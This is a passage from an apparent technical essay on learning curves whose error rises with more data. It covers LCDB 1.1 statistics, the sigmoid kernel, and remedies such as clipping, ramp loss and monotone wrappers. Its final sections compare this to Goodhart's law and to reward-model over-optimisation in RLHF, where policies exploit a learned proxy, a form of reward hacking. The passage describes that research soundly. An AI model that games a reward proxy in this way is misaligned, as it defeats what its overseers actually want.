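For each dataset, they set aside 10% of the examples for testing and 10% of the rest for validation. They use five random seeds at each stage, which gives 25 splits. Training sets start at 16 examples and grow by about 9% at each step, each containing the one before it. The learning curve shows the average error on the 25 validation sets at each training size. Most learners have three sets of curves: one with the features unchanged, one with each feature rescaled to the range 0 to 1 (min-max scaling), and one with each feature standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation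 1. All learners keep their default settings.

A learning curve counts as dipping if its error at the largest training set size is significantly higher than at some smaller size. Yan and colleagues find the size with the lowest average error and compare the 25 errors there with the 25 at the largest size, using a one-sided paired t-test at the 5% level. But noise partly determines which point is lowest, so even a flat curve will usually seem to rise from there. They therefore apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of possible comparisons.

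With 1,000 examples, for instance, training sets can contain up to 810, which gives 46 sizes. The test for a dip compares the last size with each of the other 45, so its threshold is about 0.001. A test for a rise anywhere on the curve compares all 1,035 pairs of sizes, so its threshold is about 0.00005. This stricter threshold explains why one learner dips on 39 datasets but has a significant rise on only 32, even though every dip is also a rise.

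*LCDB 1.0*, the earlier version of the database by Mohr, Viering and colleagues (2022), collected curves for 20 classifiers and concluded that the large majority were largely well-behaved. It used a quarter as many training set sizes as the new version and compared error only between neighbouring sizes, which can miss a slow rise. The new test finds dips in 4.6% of the old curves.

*Non-Monotonicity in Empirical Learning Curves* (Socol, 2023), a bachelor's thesis at Delft, uses a different test. The test retrains the learner at 20 training-set sizes around each point of the curve, fits a slope, and flags the curve if two consecutive slopes are positive. On artificial curves with added noise, it flagged 98.8% of the rising curves and 6.1% of the falling ones. At those rates, if one real curve in ten rose, more than a third of the flagged curves would be false alarms. Local slopes also cannot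 distinguish a dip from a rise that more data would reverse, which is why the comparison with the end of the curve matters.

### Which learners dip

For the 72 datasets without feature scaling, *LCDB 1.1* reports that 6.1% of curves dip and 5.0% peak. In total, 14.9% are "ill-behaved", meaning the error rises somewhere or the improvement speeds up instead of slowing down. For all 265 datasets, the figures are 6.9%, 5.7% and 15.4%. An earlier version, which lacked four newer learners that almost never dip, reported that 7.1% of curves dipped on the 72 datasets.

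The 6.1% should be 5.2%, or 97 of 1,872 curves. Yan and colleagues say they left out quadratic discriminant analysis because they could not reproduce several of its curves, but their total matches the figures for individual learners only if that method's 22 dips are included.

The table shows how many of the 72 curves dip for each of several learners. Naive Bayes classifiers treat the features as independent within each class and model each one separately. The Gaussian version fits a bell curve to each feature, and the Bernoulli version converts each feature to a yes-or-no value. The last row is for a dummy classifier that always predicts the most common label in the training set.

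| Learner | No scaling | Min-max | Standardised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support vector machine, sigmoid kernel | 41 | 41 | 39 |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| Bernoulli naive Bayes | 8 | 14 | 4 |
| k nearest neighbours | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Nearest mean | 4 | 14 | 8 |
| Ridge (least squares with a penalty) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Support vector machine, linear | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 1 | 1 | 1 |
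| Random forest | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logistic regression | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Dummy | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Of the 97 dips found without scaling, 41 come from the support vector machine with a sigmoid kernel and 22 from the two naive Bayes classifiers. The other 23 learners dip on about 2% of their curves.

Most of the linear classifiers that dip on Loog and Duin's constructed problems rarely dip on these real datasets. Without scaling, logistic regression, linear discriminant analysis and the linear support vector machine together show dips in 3 of 216 curves. The nearest mean classifier dips more often, and Yan and colleagues note that nobody had previously observed this outside toy problems.

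The newer learners CatBoost (which combines many decision trees), RealMLP (a neural network) and TabPFN (a pretrained model for small tables) do not dip on any of these datasets. TabNet, another neural network, is ill-behaved on 72% of the datasets but dips on only one. Its error mostly stays high and then drops abruptly.

Feature scaling does not remove the dips. Among the 20 learners with complete curves in all three versions, again without quadratic discriminant analysis and the dummy, 6.2% of curves dip without scaling, 6.8% with min-max scaling and 5.6% with standardisation. Scaling affects some individual learners more. With min-max scaling, the nearest mean classifier goes from 4 dips to 14, while k nearest neighbours goes from 6 to 2.

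### False alarms

With so many curves, some will pass the test for dipping by chance. Yan and colleagues point out that a 5% significance level allows up to 5% false positives in the worst case, which would be 94 of the 1,872 curves, almost as many as the 97 that passed. The total by itself is therefore weak evidence, but the uneven spread of dips across learners is stronger evidence. Chance alone would give each learner at most three or four dips on average, and the sigmoid kernel has 41.

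The actual false alarm rate is probably below 5% for most learners, because the Bonferroni correction is conservative. Seven learners have no dips in about 500 curves without scaling, where a 5% rate would produce about 25. When Yan and colleagues switched to Holm's method, which is less conservative, the share of ill-behaved curves rose from about 15% to 19%.

The dummy classifier offers a rough check on these rates, although Yan and colleagues exclude it from their analysis because it does not learn anything meaningful. With unlimited data it predicts the most common class, which is the best a classifier can do without features, so it cannot dip in the strict sense. Yet it is labelled as dipping on 10 of the 265 datasets, or 3.8%. Logistic regression, the linear support vector machine, the perceptron and all the tree-based learners are labelled as dipping no more often. Most of the dummy's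 curves are flat, and the test may behave differently on curves that change more, but the comparison suggests that a rate of 2 or 3% is weak evidence of dipping.

The t-test also wrongly assumes that the 25 repetitions are independent. They all reuse the same dataset, and any two of the largest training sets share roughly 80 to 90% of their examples. The test can therefore understate how much the result would change with a new dataset from the same source.

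When errors vary little from split to split, the test can detect a rise too small to matter in practice. The share of dipping curves therefore does not measure how much accuracy was lost by adding data.

### Curves that end too early or start too late

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a curve labelled as dipping may lose that label if it is extended to larger training sets. For example, in the one-weight problem with its rare examples at a distance of 50, the expected error rises from about 0.29 with 16 training examples to 0.36 with 810. A curve that stopped there would meet the database's definition of a dip, although the rise is temporary.

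Linear discriminant analysis peaks on 27 of the 72 benchmark datasets, usually when the number of training examples is close to the number of features. If a dataset has more features than examples, the curve may end before the error falls again. The method dips on only 1 of the 72 benchmark datasets but on 18 of the other 193, and some of those 18 could be unfinished peaks.

The test can also miss dips. On Loog and Duin's problem with the split class, a curve that starts at 16 examples would leave out much of the rise in the nearest mean classifier's error. On a problem like their large ring, the data may run out before the error starts to rise.

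### Default settings can interact with the amount of data

A learner's default settings may suit some training set sizes better than others. Yan and colleagues reply that the community behind scikit-learn, the software library that supplies most of the learners, chose reasonable defaults, and that the rises often persist under different scalings. They leave tuning to future work because building the database already took 800,000 hours of processor time.

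That answer justifies interest in the curves, but it does not separate the effect of the defaults from that of the surrogate loss. For example, the k nearest neighbours classifier uses five neighbours by default, whatever the size of the training set. The previous section showed that a fixed number of neighbours can produce a dip without any surrogate loss, so this default could have caused the classifier's six dips.

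Preprocessing can also interact with training set size. By default, scikit-learn's Bernoulli naive Bayes turns each feature into "above zero" or "not above zero". Min-max scaling sets each feature's lowest training value to zero. With 16 training examples, about 6% of new examples fall at or below that value. With 1,000, about 0.1% do, so a continuous feature becomes nearly constant and the classifier can learn almost nothing from it. This may be why the learner dips on 14 datasets with min-max scaling but only 4 with standardisation, where zero is the average. We could test this conjecture by moving the threshold.

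Yan and colleagues traced one pattern to an implementation detail. The learning curves of their standard neural network, a multilayer perceptron, peaked at the same training set sizes on many datasets. The network learns from small batches, and when the batch size does not divide the training set evenly, the last batch can contain only a few examples, which disrupts training. With scikit-learn's default batches of 200, a training set of 609 leaves a last batch of nine. The peaks disappeared when the researchers standardised the features. Although these were peaks rather than dips, a similar detail could affect the end of a curve.

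### The sigmoid kernel

A support vector machine can draw curved boundaries by replacing the dot product of two examples, x·x′, with another function of them, called a kernel. With a suitable kernel, this amounts to fitting a linear classifier in a space with more features. The sigmoid kernel is

$$k(x, x') = \tanh(a\,x\cdot x' + r)$$

where a and r are settings.

For many values of those settings, including scikit-learn's default r = 0, this function is not the dot product of any set of features. We can check this with a = 1 and two examples, x = 1 and x′ = 2. If k were a dot product, the squared distance between them in the new space would be

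$$k(1,1) + k(2,2) - 2k(1,2) \approx 0.76 + 1.00 - 1.93 = -0.17$$

and a squared distance cannot be negative.

The usual theory of support vector machines therefore does not apply. Training may no longer be a convex problem, so the algorithm can stop at a solution that does not have the lowest possible loss. The penalty on large weights can also become negative, and then it no longer restrains the fit. The explanation of dipping in the earlier sections assumes that the learner approaches the lowest surrogate risk in its class, which is not guaranteed here.

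The hinge loss alone cannot explain the sigmoid kernel's 41 dips, because the other support vector machines in the database use the same loss and rarely dip. Without scaling, the linear kernel dips on two of the 72 datasets, the Gaussian kernel on one and the polynomial kernel on none. Either minimising the hinge loss works badly over the class of functions the sigmoid kernel produces, or the training algorithm fails to minimise the loss.

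The default strength of the penalty could also contribute to the dips. Support vector machines minimise ½‖w‖² plus C times the sum of the hinge losses, where w is the weight vector and C is 1 by default. Dividing this by Cn, where n is the number of training examples, gives the average hinge loss plus ‖w‖²/(2Cn). The factor 1/(2Cn) falls from about 0.03 with 16 examples to about 0.0001 with 4,096, so the learner minimises a different function at each training set size. Since the other kernels have the same default, this could explain the dips only in combination with the sigmoid kernel. Repeating the experiment with C proportional to 1/n would show whether the change in the penalty matters.

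No later work seems to have explained these dips. Soeters (2025), in *The Effect of Domain Shift on Learning Curve Extrapolation*, another Delft bachelor's thesis, singles out the sigmoid kernel for its heavy dipping, but the thesis examines how well a network trained on one learner's curves can extrapolate another's, not why the curves dip. Yan and colleagues call the causes of ill-behaved curves an open problem. On a dataset of endgames from the board game dou shou qi, they also found severe dipping in ensemble methods, which are otherwise very well-behaved, and they have no explanation for that either.

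### How to identify the cause

To find out whether a surrogate loss causes a dip, we would need to plot the surrogate risk alongside the error. For a learner with a fixed hypothesis class, we would compare the classifiers trained at the size with the lowest error with those trained at the largest size, measuring the surrogate loss of both on new data. If the earlier classifiers have lower error but higher surrogate risk, the extra data has reduced the surrogate risk at the expense of accuracy, as the theory predicts. If the earlier classifiers are better on both measures, the later ones are worse even on the loss they were trained to minimise, and the cause is more likely to be the training algorithm or the default settings.

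*Learning Curves Database 1.1* (2025), the public record of the files, includes curves for both the error and the logistic loss (there called log-loss). Logistic regression and the multilayer perceptron minimise the logistic loss plus a penalty on the weights, so anyone could check whether this loss falls where their error rises. But these learners seldom dip, and without scaling, logistic regression does so on only 5 of the 265 datasets and the multilayer perceptron on 11. The relevant loss for the sigmoid kernel is the hinge loss, which the files do not contain. Yan and colleagues also stored the learners' outputs, so it might be possible to calculate the hinge loss from them without retraining the learners.

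Gaussian naive Bayes is probably the best classifier in which to look for the kind of dip Loog and Duin described. It dips on 14 to 18 of the 72 datasets, its assumption that features are independent is usually wrong, and its training maximises likelihood, while the curve measures error. The likelihood is that of the features and the label together, so the published logistic loss would not be the right comparison. Training only estimates class frequencies, averages and variances, so one can check whether the classifier has nearly stopped changing by the end of the curve. If it has, the final error should be close to the limit, and the rise is probably permanent.

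Yan and colleagues ran an experiment that bears indirectly on misspecification. Standard practice turns a categorical feature, such as colour, into several yes-or-no features, only one of which can be "yes". This violates naive Bayes's assumption that features are independent, so they built variants that treat each categorical feature as a whole. On the 265 datasets, the share of ill-behaved curves fell from 24.9% to 21.5% for Gaussian naive Bayes but rose slightly for the other three versions. The test is weak because the variants are identical to the standard versions on datasets without categorical features and still assume that different features are independent.

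## What prevents a dip, and what does it cost?

A dip disappears if training converges to a good classifier, or if the learner stops before it converges to a bad one. We can change what training converges to by transforming the features, enlarging the hypothesis class or replacing the loss. Each change requires knowledge of the problem, more data or more computation. To stop in time, we choose among trained models by their error on held-out data. This works with any learner, but it can only keep a good classifier that training has already produced.

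### Repairing the one-weight problem

In the one-weight problem, least squares approaches an error of 0.80 because the rare examples, at a distance of 1000, outweigh the ordinary ones. The simplest fix is to clip the feature, replacing any x above 1 with 1 and any x below −1 with −1. After clipping, yx is 1 for 80% of examples and −1 for the rest, so the weight approaches 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 and the error approaches 0.20, the lowest error in the class.

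Clipping discards information, though. An example at 1000 becomes identical to one at 1, so no classifier can get below an error of 0.20 on the clipped data, while the Bayes error on the original data is 0.19. A higher clipping limit, such as 50, also removes the dip but leaves the temporary rise described earlier for rare examples at that distance.

Adding a second weight keeps the information. Let f(x) = wx when x is between −1 and 1, and f(x) = vx otherwise. The ordinary examples determine w, which approaches 0.62, and the rare ones determine v, which is −0.001. Both weights have the right sign, so the error approaches 0.19. The squared risk approaches 0.614, the lowest possible for any function, so the class is no longer misspecified.

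We can also leave the data and the class alone and put a ceiling on the loss. The ramp loss used here is the hinge loss capped at 2:

$$\varphi(m) = \min\big(2,\ \max(0,\ 1-m)\big)$$

With the ramp loss, a rare example on the wrong side has a loss of 2, however far away it is. The ramp risk is 0.40 at w = 1 and 0.991 at the best negative weight, w = −0.001, so minimising it exactly gives a positive w.

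That minimum is hard to find. At w = 0 the ramp risk is 1. Increasing w slightly raises the risk, because the rare examples quickly reach the ceiling, and the risk only starts to fall after w = 0.001. Since decreasing w lowers the risk immediately, a descent algorithm that starts at w = 0 stops at w = −0.001, with an error of 0.80. It finds the good solution if it starts at w = 0.6, the weight fitted to the clipped data.

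The table gives the expected error under each remedy. The ramp column assumes the algorithm finds the exact minimum. The learner in the last column stores the majority label for each of the four values of x and guesses at random for a value it has not seen.

| n | Least squares | Clipped x | Second weight | Ramp loss | Separate answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.314 | 0.320 | 0.407 |
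| 7 | 0.257 | 0.220 | 0.213 | 0.221 | 0.263 |
| 25 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.194 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 101 | 0.583 | 0.200 | 0.192 | 0.200 | 0.193 |
| limit | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.190 | 0.200 | 0.190 |

A penalty on large weights does not prevent the dip here. Adding λw² to the sum of squared losses adds λ to the denominator of the fitted weight, which shrinks w but doesn't change its sign. In *Making Learners (More) Monotone*, Viering, Mey and Loog (2020) tested a penalty on Loog and Duin's dipping problem, choosing its strength on validation data. The error, averaged over the learning curve, was 0.49 with or without the penalty. The same procedure removed the peak on a problem with peaking.

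### When the repairs carry over to other problems

For a calibrated loss, a richer class is certain to work if it contains the function with the lowest surrogate risk of any function. A richer class that lacks this function may not help at all. In the one-weight problem, adding a cubic term, f(x) = wx + ux³, also lowers the limit error to 0.19, because two coefficients can match the right outputs at two distances. But if half of the rare examples move from a distance of 1000 to 500, there are three distances to match. Least squares then fits the distant points and gets the sign wrong at x = 1, which returns the limit error to 0.80. The second weight still works, but it requires knowing where to separate the near points from the far ones.

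Full flexibility requires no such knowledge, but it increases variance. With seven training examples, the learner with separate answers has a higher expected error than unrepaired least squares, 0.263 against 0.257, because it splits its examples among four values. Twenty yes-or-no features would have over a million combinations, and 10,000 examples would cover less than 1% of them. Loog and colleagues describe a learner of this kind, called memorize, which gives a default label to anything that was not in its training data. Its expected error never rises with more data on any distribution. If the features are continuous, however, new examples almost never match a training example, so it hardly learns anything.

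A transformation has to match the cause of the failure. Clipping also fixes the separable three-point problem, where it moves the distant examples from 20 to 1 and the cut-off from 2.4 to 0.5. It doesn't help with the split class, which has clusters at −1 and 1 around a central class at 0, because every point is already within the clipping range. Replacing x with its absolute value solves that problem, since f(x) = 2|x| − 1 gives the correct label at all three points. But on the one-weight problem, taking absolute values would remove the sign of x, which carries the signal.

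The ramp loss requires less knowledge of the problem and has a general guarantee for linear classifiers. The following argument for the guarantee is not taken from any paper. If we multiply the output of the best linear classifier, which has error R, by larger and larger constants, its ramp loss goes to 0 on each example it gets right and to 2 on each one it gets wrong. Its ramp risk therefore approaches 2R, assuming that no examples lie exactly on the boundary. This means the linear classifier with the lowest ramp risk has a ramp risk of at most 2R. Its ramp loss is at least 1 on each example it gets wrong, so its error is also at most 2R.

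No convex loss has a guarantee like this. On the four points where every convex loss fails, with v = 0.1 and M = 0.05, the lowest ramp risk is 0.20 for the good classifier and 0.945 for the reversed one. Minimizing the ramp loss also gives a good cut-off for the split class, with an error of 0.25.

The drawback of the ramp loss is that it is computationally hard to minimise. If we lower the cap from 2 to 1, the same argument shows that minimising the ramp loss also minimises the error. So an algorithm that could always find this minimum on a training set would solve the NP-hard problem of minimising mistakes, which surrogate losses are meant to avoid. In practice, an algorithm finds a local minimum, which the guarantee does not cover.

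### Choosing the training set size

If the limit classifier is bad and nobody knows how to repair it, one option is to train on less data. Loog and colleagues point out that discarding arbitrary training examples can sometimes lower a learner's expected error. Training set size then becomes a setting to tune on held-out data, like the strength of a regularization penalty.

This works well in the one-weight problem. Suppose we have 46 examples, train a classifier on each of three separate groups of seven, and use the other 25 examples to choose among the three classifiers. Each group gives a positive weight about 90% of the time, so all three fail less than once in a thousand attempts. Using the held-out examples, we then almost always choose a good classifier, and the expected error is about 0.20, compared with 0.42 for least squares trained on all 46 examples.

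The choice is easy because the candidates have errors of 0.20 and 0.80. If two models instead had errors of 0.20 and 0.22 and disagreed on a tenth of examples, picking the better one 95% of the time would take nearly 700 held-out examples. Avoiding a shallow dip may not be worth collecting that many.

Separate groups also matter. If each training set contains the previous one, a single early rare example spoils every later candidate.

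### Wrappers that refuse to get worse

Viering and colleagues turned held-out selection into a wrapper that can be used with any existing learner. The wrapper splits each new batch of data into a training part and a validation part. It trains a new model on all earlier data plus the new training part, then compares it with the current model on the validation part. It switches only if the new model is significantly better, based on a test that uses only the examples on which the two models disagree. The validation part is then added to the training data. If the test has a false alarm rate of α in each round, the probability that the error never rises over k rounds is at least (1 − α)ᵏ.

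On Loog and Duin's problem, with 10 training and 40 validation examples per batch and 150 rounds, Viering and colleagues found that the wrapper lowered the average error over the curve from 0.49 to 0.38. A version that uses cross-validation instead of a test reached 0.28 but has no guarantee against rises in error. With the test, error rose in almost none of the rounds, although at α = 0.05 the formula's lower bound on the probability of a curve without rises is below 0.001. A smaller α would raise that bound but make switching to a new model harder. Even at 0.05, a new model that loses no disagreements must win at least five, so a wrapper with four validation examples per batch could never switch. The wrapper can also slow learning. On the peaking problem, it raised the average error from 0.198 to 0.208, and Viering and Loog ask whether there will always be a trade-off between monotonicity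 and speed.

*Risk-Monotonicity in Statistical Learning* (Mhammedi, 2020) removed the need for separate validation data when the loss is bounded, as the error is. The method compares two models on the training data and switches only if the improvement exceeds a margin that allows for overfitting. With high probability, the error never rises once the training set exceeds a certain size. With n training examples, the method may have to train the learner n times. Its excess error over the best classifier in the class is at most about three times the original learner's, plus a term that shrinks as n grows. This bound guarantees little for a learner that dips. In the one-weight problem, the original learner's excess error approaches 0.60, so the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible error.

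Neither method guarantees that the expected error never rises. Suppose the current model has an error of 0.20 and the new one 0.80. If an unlucky held-out sample causes a switch to the new model once in a thousand times, the expected error rises to 0.2006. *Monotone Learning* (Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues, 2022) solves this by deliberately making the model slightly worse. With two labels, its wrapper first swaps the labels if that lowers the error on some of the data, which keeps the expected error below one half. It then changes some predictions at random, and changes fewer as the data grow. The gain from reducing this noise outweighs the risk of a wrong switch. Any classification learner can therefore be made monotone in expected error.

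Their wrapper may not preserve the low error at the bottom of a dip. With m examples, its expected error is at most that of the original learner at some size between about m/30 and m, plus a term of order √(log m / m). If the original learner does well over a thirtyfold range of large sizes, the wrapper keeps that performance permanently. But the guarantee barely limits the error when the learner is at its best with seven examples, as in the one-weight problem, because the added term is large when m is small.

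All of these wrappers choose among models produced by the original learner, which still minimises the same surrogate loss. Suppose we apply the wrapper with the significance test to the one-weight problem, again with 10 training and 40 validation examples per batch. The first model has a positive weight about 89% of the time, and the wrapper then keeps it almost regardless of later candidates. If the first ten examples include a rare one, the first model has a negative weight, but so do nearly all later candidates, so the wrapper rarely has a better model to switch to. The expected error settles at about 0.26, which is far below 0.80, but clipping would reduce it to 0.20 with the same data.

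### Should a learner be judged by its errors or by its surrogate loss?

All the remedies so far aim to lower the error. Loog and colleagues argue that researchers who compare classifiers should also report the surrogate loss on new data. They suspect that only the surrogate loss allows performance guarantees that hold without strong assumptions about the data.

They anticipate the objection that only errors matter. They reply that anyone who took this position to the extreme would have to minimise the error directly and accept the computational difficulties. They add that mistakes in a hospital or a factory are seldom equally serious, so the error rate is not the true loss either, and the true loss may be unknown.

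The first reply is weak, because someone who cares only about errors can still train on a surrogate loss because it is easier to minimise. Held-out selection, for example, trains models with one loss and chooses among them with another.

The second reply is right about costs, but it supports weighting the kinds of mistake differently, not counting squared losses. Users are still harmed by wrong decisions. In the one-weight problem, a negative weight makes four times as many mistakes of each kind as a positive one. Its weighted error is therefore four times as high, however the kinds are weighted, even though it has the lower squared risk with unlimited data.

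The surrogate loss matters in its own right when people use a classifier's outputs as well as its labels. With squared loss, (1 + f(x))/2 estimates the probability of label +1. At x = 1 the true probability is 0.81. The limit classifier gives 0.4995, so a user who reads the output can see that the prediction is hardly better than a guess, while a user who sees only the label gets a wrong answer with no sign of that uncertainty. The classifier with w = 0.6 gives 0.80 at x = 1, but 300.5 at x = 1000, which cannot be a probability. Reporting both surrogate loss and error would reveal both defects. Error is the better measure for choosing a classifier that only assigns labels, weighted by the harm each kind of mistake does where that is known.

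### Guarantees for unlabelled data

How performance is judged matters most in semi-supervised learning, where unlabelled examples can raise the error. A semi-supervised method is called safe if it is guaranteed to do no worse than training on the labelled examples alone.

Better estimates are not enough to prevent a dip. Loog's *Constrained Parameter Estimation for Semi-Supervised Learning* adapts the nearest mean classifier by shifting both class averages equally until their weighted average matches the average of all the data, labelled and unlabelled. This generally makes the estimated boundary position vary less. The method beat ordinary training in most experiments on six real datasets. In one experiment, with only two labelled examples, its error was higher than that of ordinary training and kept rising as unlabelled data were added.

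Loog's explanation is that when a classifier has the two sides mixed up, a well-placed boundary causes more errors than a poorly placed one. For two bell-shaped classes with a standard deviation of 1 and centres 2 apart, a boundary exactly halfway between the centres gives an error rate of 0.16 if the sides are labelled correctly and 0.84 if they are reversed. If the boundary is off by 1, the error rates are 0.26 with correct labels and 0.74 with reversed ones. Unlabelled data can improve the boundary's position but cannot show which class is on which side.

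Loog (2015), in *Contrastive Pessimistic Likelihood Estimation for Semi-Supervised Classification*, obtained a guarantee by measuring the log-likelihood instead. Let L(θ, q) be the log-likelihood of parameters θ on all the examples when the unlabelled ones have labels q, which may be fractional. Let θ₀ be the parameters fitted to the labelled examples alone. The method chooses

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta\ \min_q\ \big[L(\theta, q) - L(\theta_0, q)\big]$$

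so it looks for the largest improvement over θ₀ that holds even under the least favourable labelling. Choosing θ₀ itself gives an improvement of zero under every labelling, so the best choice cannot give less than zero. The true labelling is one of those considered. The log-likelihood on the full training set, with its true labels, is therefore never worse than with θ₀.

For linear discriminant analysis, Loog proved that the improvement is almost always strictly positive if the features are continuous and there is at least one unlabelled example. This is because the model also describes how the features are distributed. A model fitted only to the labelled examples reproduces their average, which almost surely differs from the average of all the examples. Correcting the model's average improves the likelihood whatever the missing labels are.

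The same construction fails for error. Suppose a new classifier changes the predictions on five unlabelled examples. The least favourable labelling agrees with the old classifier on all five, so the change counts as five extra mistakes. Under that labelling, the new classifier makes fewer mistakes overall only if it corrects more than five on the labelled examples. If the old classifier already makes as few mistakes as possible on those, the safest choice is to leave every prediction unchanged, and the unlabelled data are useless.

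Loog's experiments on 16 datasets showed improvements in both log-likelihood and error on new examples, but the theorem covers only the log-likelihood on the training set. Loog and colleagues use dipping to argue that no similar guarantee can exist for error. If extra labelled examples can raise the expected error, they reason, unlabelled ones cannot be guaranteed to lower it. A user who needs fewer mistakes therefore still has to check the error on labelled held-out data, which are scarce when semi-supervised learning is most attractive.

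## How is dipping related to over-optimising a proxy?

A learner that dips minimises a measurable proxy, the surrogate risk, when its user wants a low error. More training data lets it minimise the proxy more precisely, but beyond some point this raises the error. In the one-weight problem, the squared risk and the error both fell as the training set grew to seven examples. With more examples, the squared risk kept falling while the error rose.

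Language models trained to please a learned judge produce a curve of the same shape. There, however, more data usually help.

### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 work on monetary policy, Charles Goodhart observed that patterns in data tend to break down when people try to use them for control (*Embedded Agency*, 2019). The familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the reformulation and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it.

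David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the ways a proxy can fail into four types, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. In regressional failure, the proxy differs from the goal, for instance by random noise, so the best scores are partly due to luck. In extremal failure, the relationship between proxy and goal changes when someone pushes the proxy to an extreme. In causal failure, the two are correlated, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. In adversarial failure, someone games the proxy.

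Extremal failure is the closest match to dipping. Dipping involves no adversary, and ordinary regressional failure only makes progress slower than it looks. For example, if the proxy equals the goal plus independent noise, and the goal and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, each extra unit of proxy score brings half a unit of the goal on average. However, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the noise has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest proxy scores.

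The match is still loose. In the one-weight problem, minimising the squared loss on ordinary examples gives the right sign, and the loss and the error rate stop agreeing at the rare examples a thousand units away. But those examples belonged to the distribution from the start, and a larger sample is just more likely to include them. The split class has no extreme examples. A dip is extreme in how closely the learner minimises the surrogate risk.

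### Over-optimising a reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses from a language model, and a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer. Developers then train the language model, called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can be optimised against a proxy before its true performance falls. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

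They used two methods of optimisation. Best-of-N draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In both cases, the gold score first rose and later fell. With d as the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, the gold scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

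where α and β depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-N formula peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting value at d = α/β, which is four times the divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with N up to 1,000, a divergence of about 6. They then tested it with N up to 60,000, a divergence of about 10, and it predicted the new scores well.

They expect extremal failure to be the main cause of the decline. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. This is an interpretation of the curves, which the experiment did not test separately.

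A toy example of over-optimisation, not taken from any paper, can have arithmetic close to that of a dip. Suppose 99% of responses have a true reward drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the proxy scores them exactly right. The other 1% are faulty, with a true reward of −5 and a proxy score of 10. Best-of-N picks a faulty response whenever the N responses include one. The chance that they include none is 0.99 to the power N, just as it is for rare examples in the one-weight problem. The expected true reward rises from −0.05 with one response to 0.93 with eight, then falls to −2.25 with a hundred.

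In this toy problem, though, N is the number of responses tried against a finished reward model, whereas in a dip n is the number of training examples. More comparisons could teach the reward model to recognise faulty responses. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a reward model with 12 million parameters did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. Four passes over the same comparisons gave no higher gold score than one pass, but four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

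The table sets dipping beside over-optimisation and overfitting, which Gao and colleagues also regard as a special case of Goodhart's law.

| | Proxy | Goal | What brings the proxy closer to its optimum | What more training data do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overfitting | Loss on the training set | Loss on new data | A richer class or longer training | Bring the proxy closer to the goal |
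| Reward over-optimisation | Score from a learned reward model | True reward | More search or training against the reward model | Usually improve the proxy |
| Dipping | Surrogate risk | Error | More training data | Leave the proxy unchanged and bring the learner closer to its optimum |

In a dip, sampling noise was what kept the learner away from a bad classifier, and more data remove that protection.

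The remedies therefore differ. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that penalising divergence from the initial policy had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Someone who stops optimising the policy early can still use every comparison to train the reward model, whereas stopping early to avoid a dip means training the classifier on fewer examples.

### What later work has changed

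Studies since 2022 have continued to find the rise and fall. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. It also occurs in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites earlier work in which, under such methods, a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion.

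The larger change concerns the amount of preference data. Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one: the gain in true reward grows roughly like

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence from the initial policy. Whichever is smaller, log M or K, limits the gain.

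To test the part about M, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-N with N up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts. The highest gold score rose with M. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that score, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. Plain log M explained almost as much, at 99.0%, but taking its square root improved the fit more clearly for the two larger proxies.

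Either way, returns diminish quickly. If the fitted formula continues to hold, another gain as large as the one between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would require about 1.2 billion comparisons. Still, Aouad and colleagues report slow improvement and no decline.

Their theory cannot rule out a dip for every reward model. The upper limit on the gain holds however the comparisons are used, but the proof that a policy can come near that limit assumes an ideal proxy, which scores each response by its average true reward given all the comparisons. For this proxy, the expected proxy score of any policy equals its expected true reward, so maximising the proxy score does no harm. A reward model that cannot represent those averages has no such guarantee.

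### When the model of human choices is wrong

The closest relative of dipping would be a reward model that itself gets worse as comparisons accumulate. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response y a reward r(y) and assumes that people choose between two responses with probability

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

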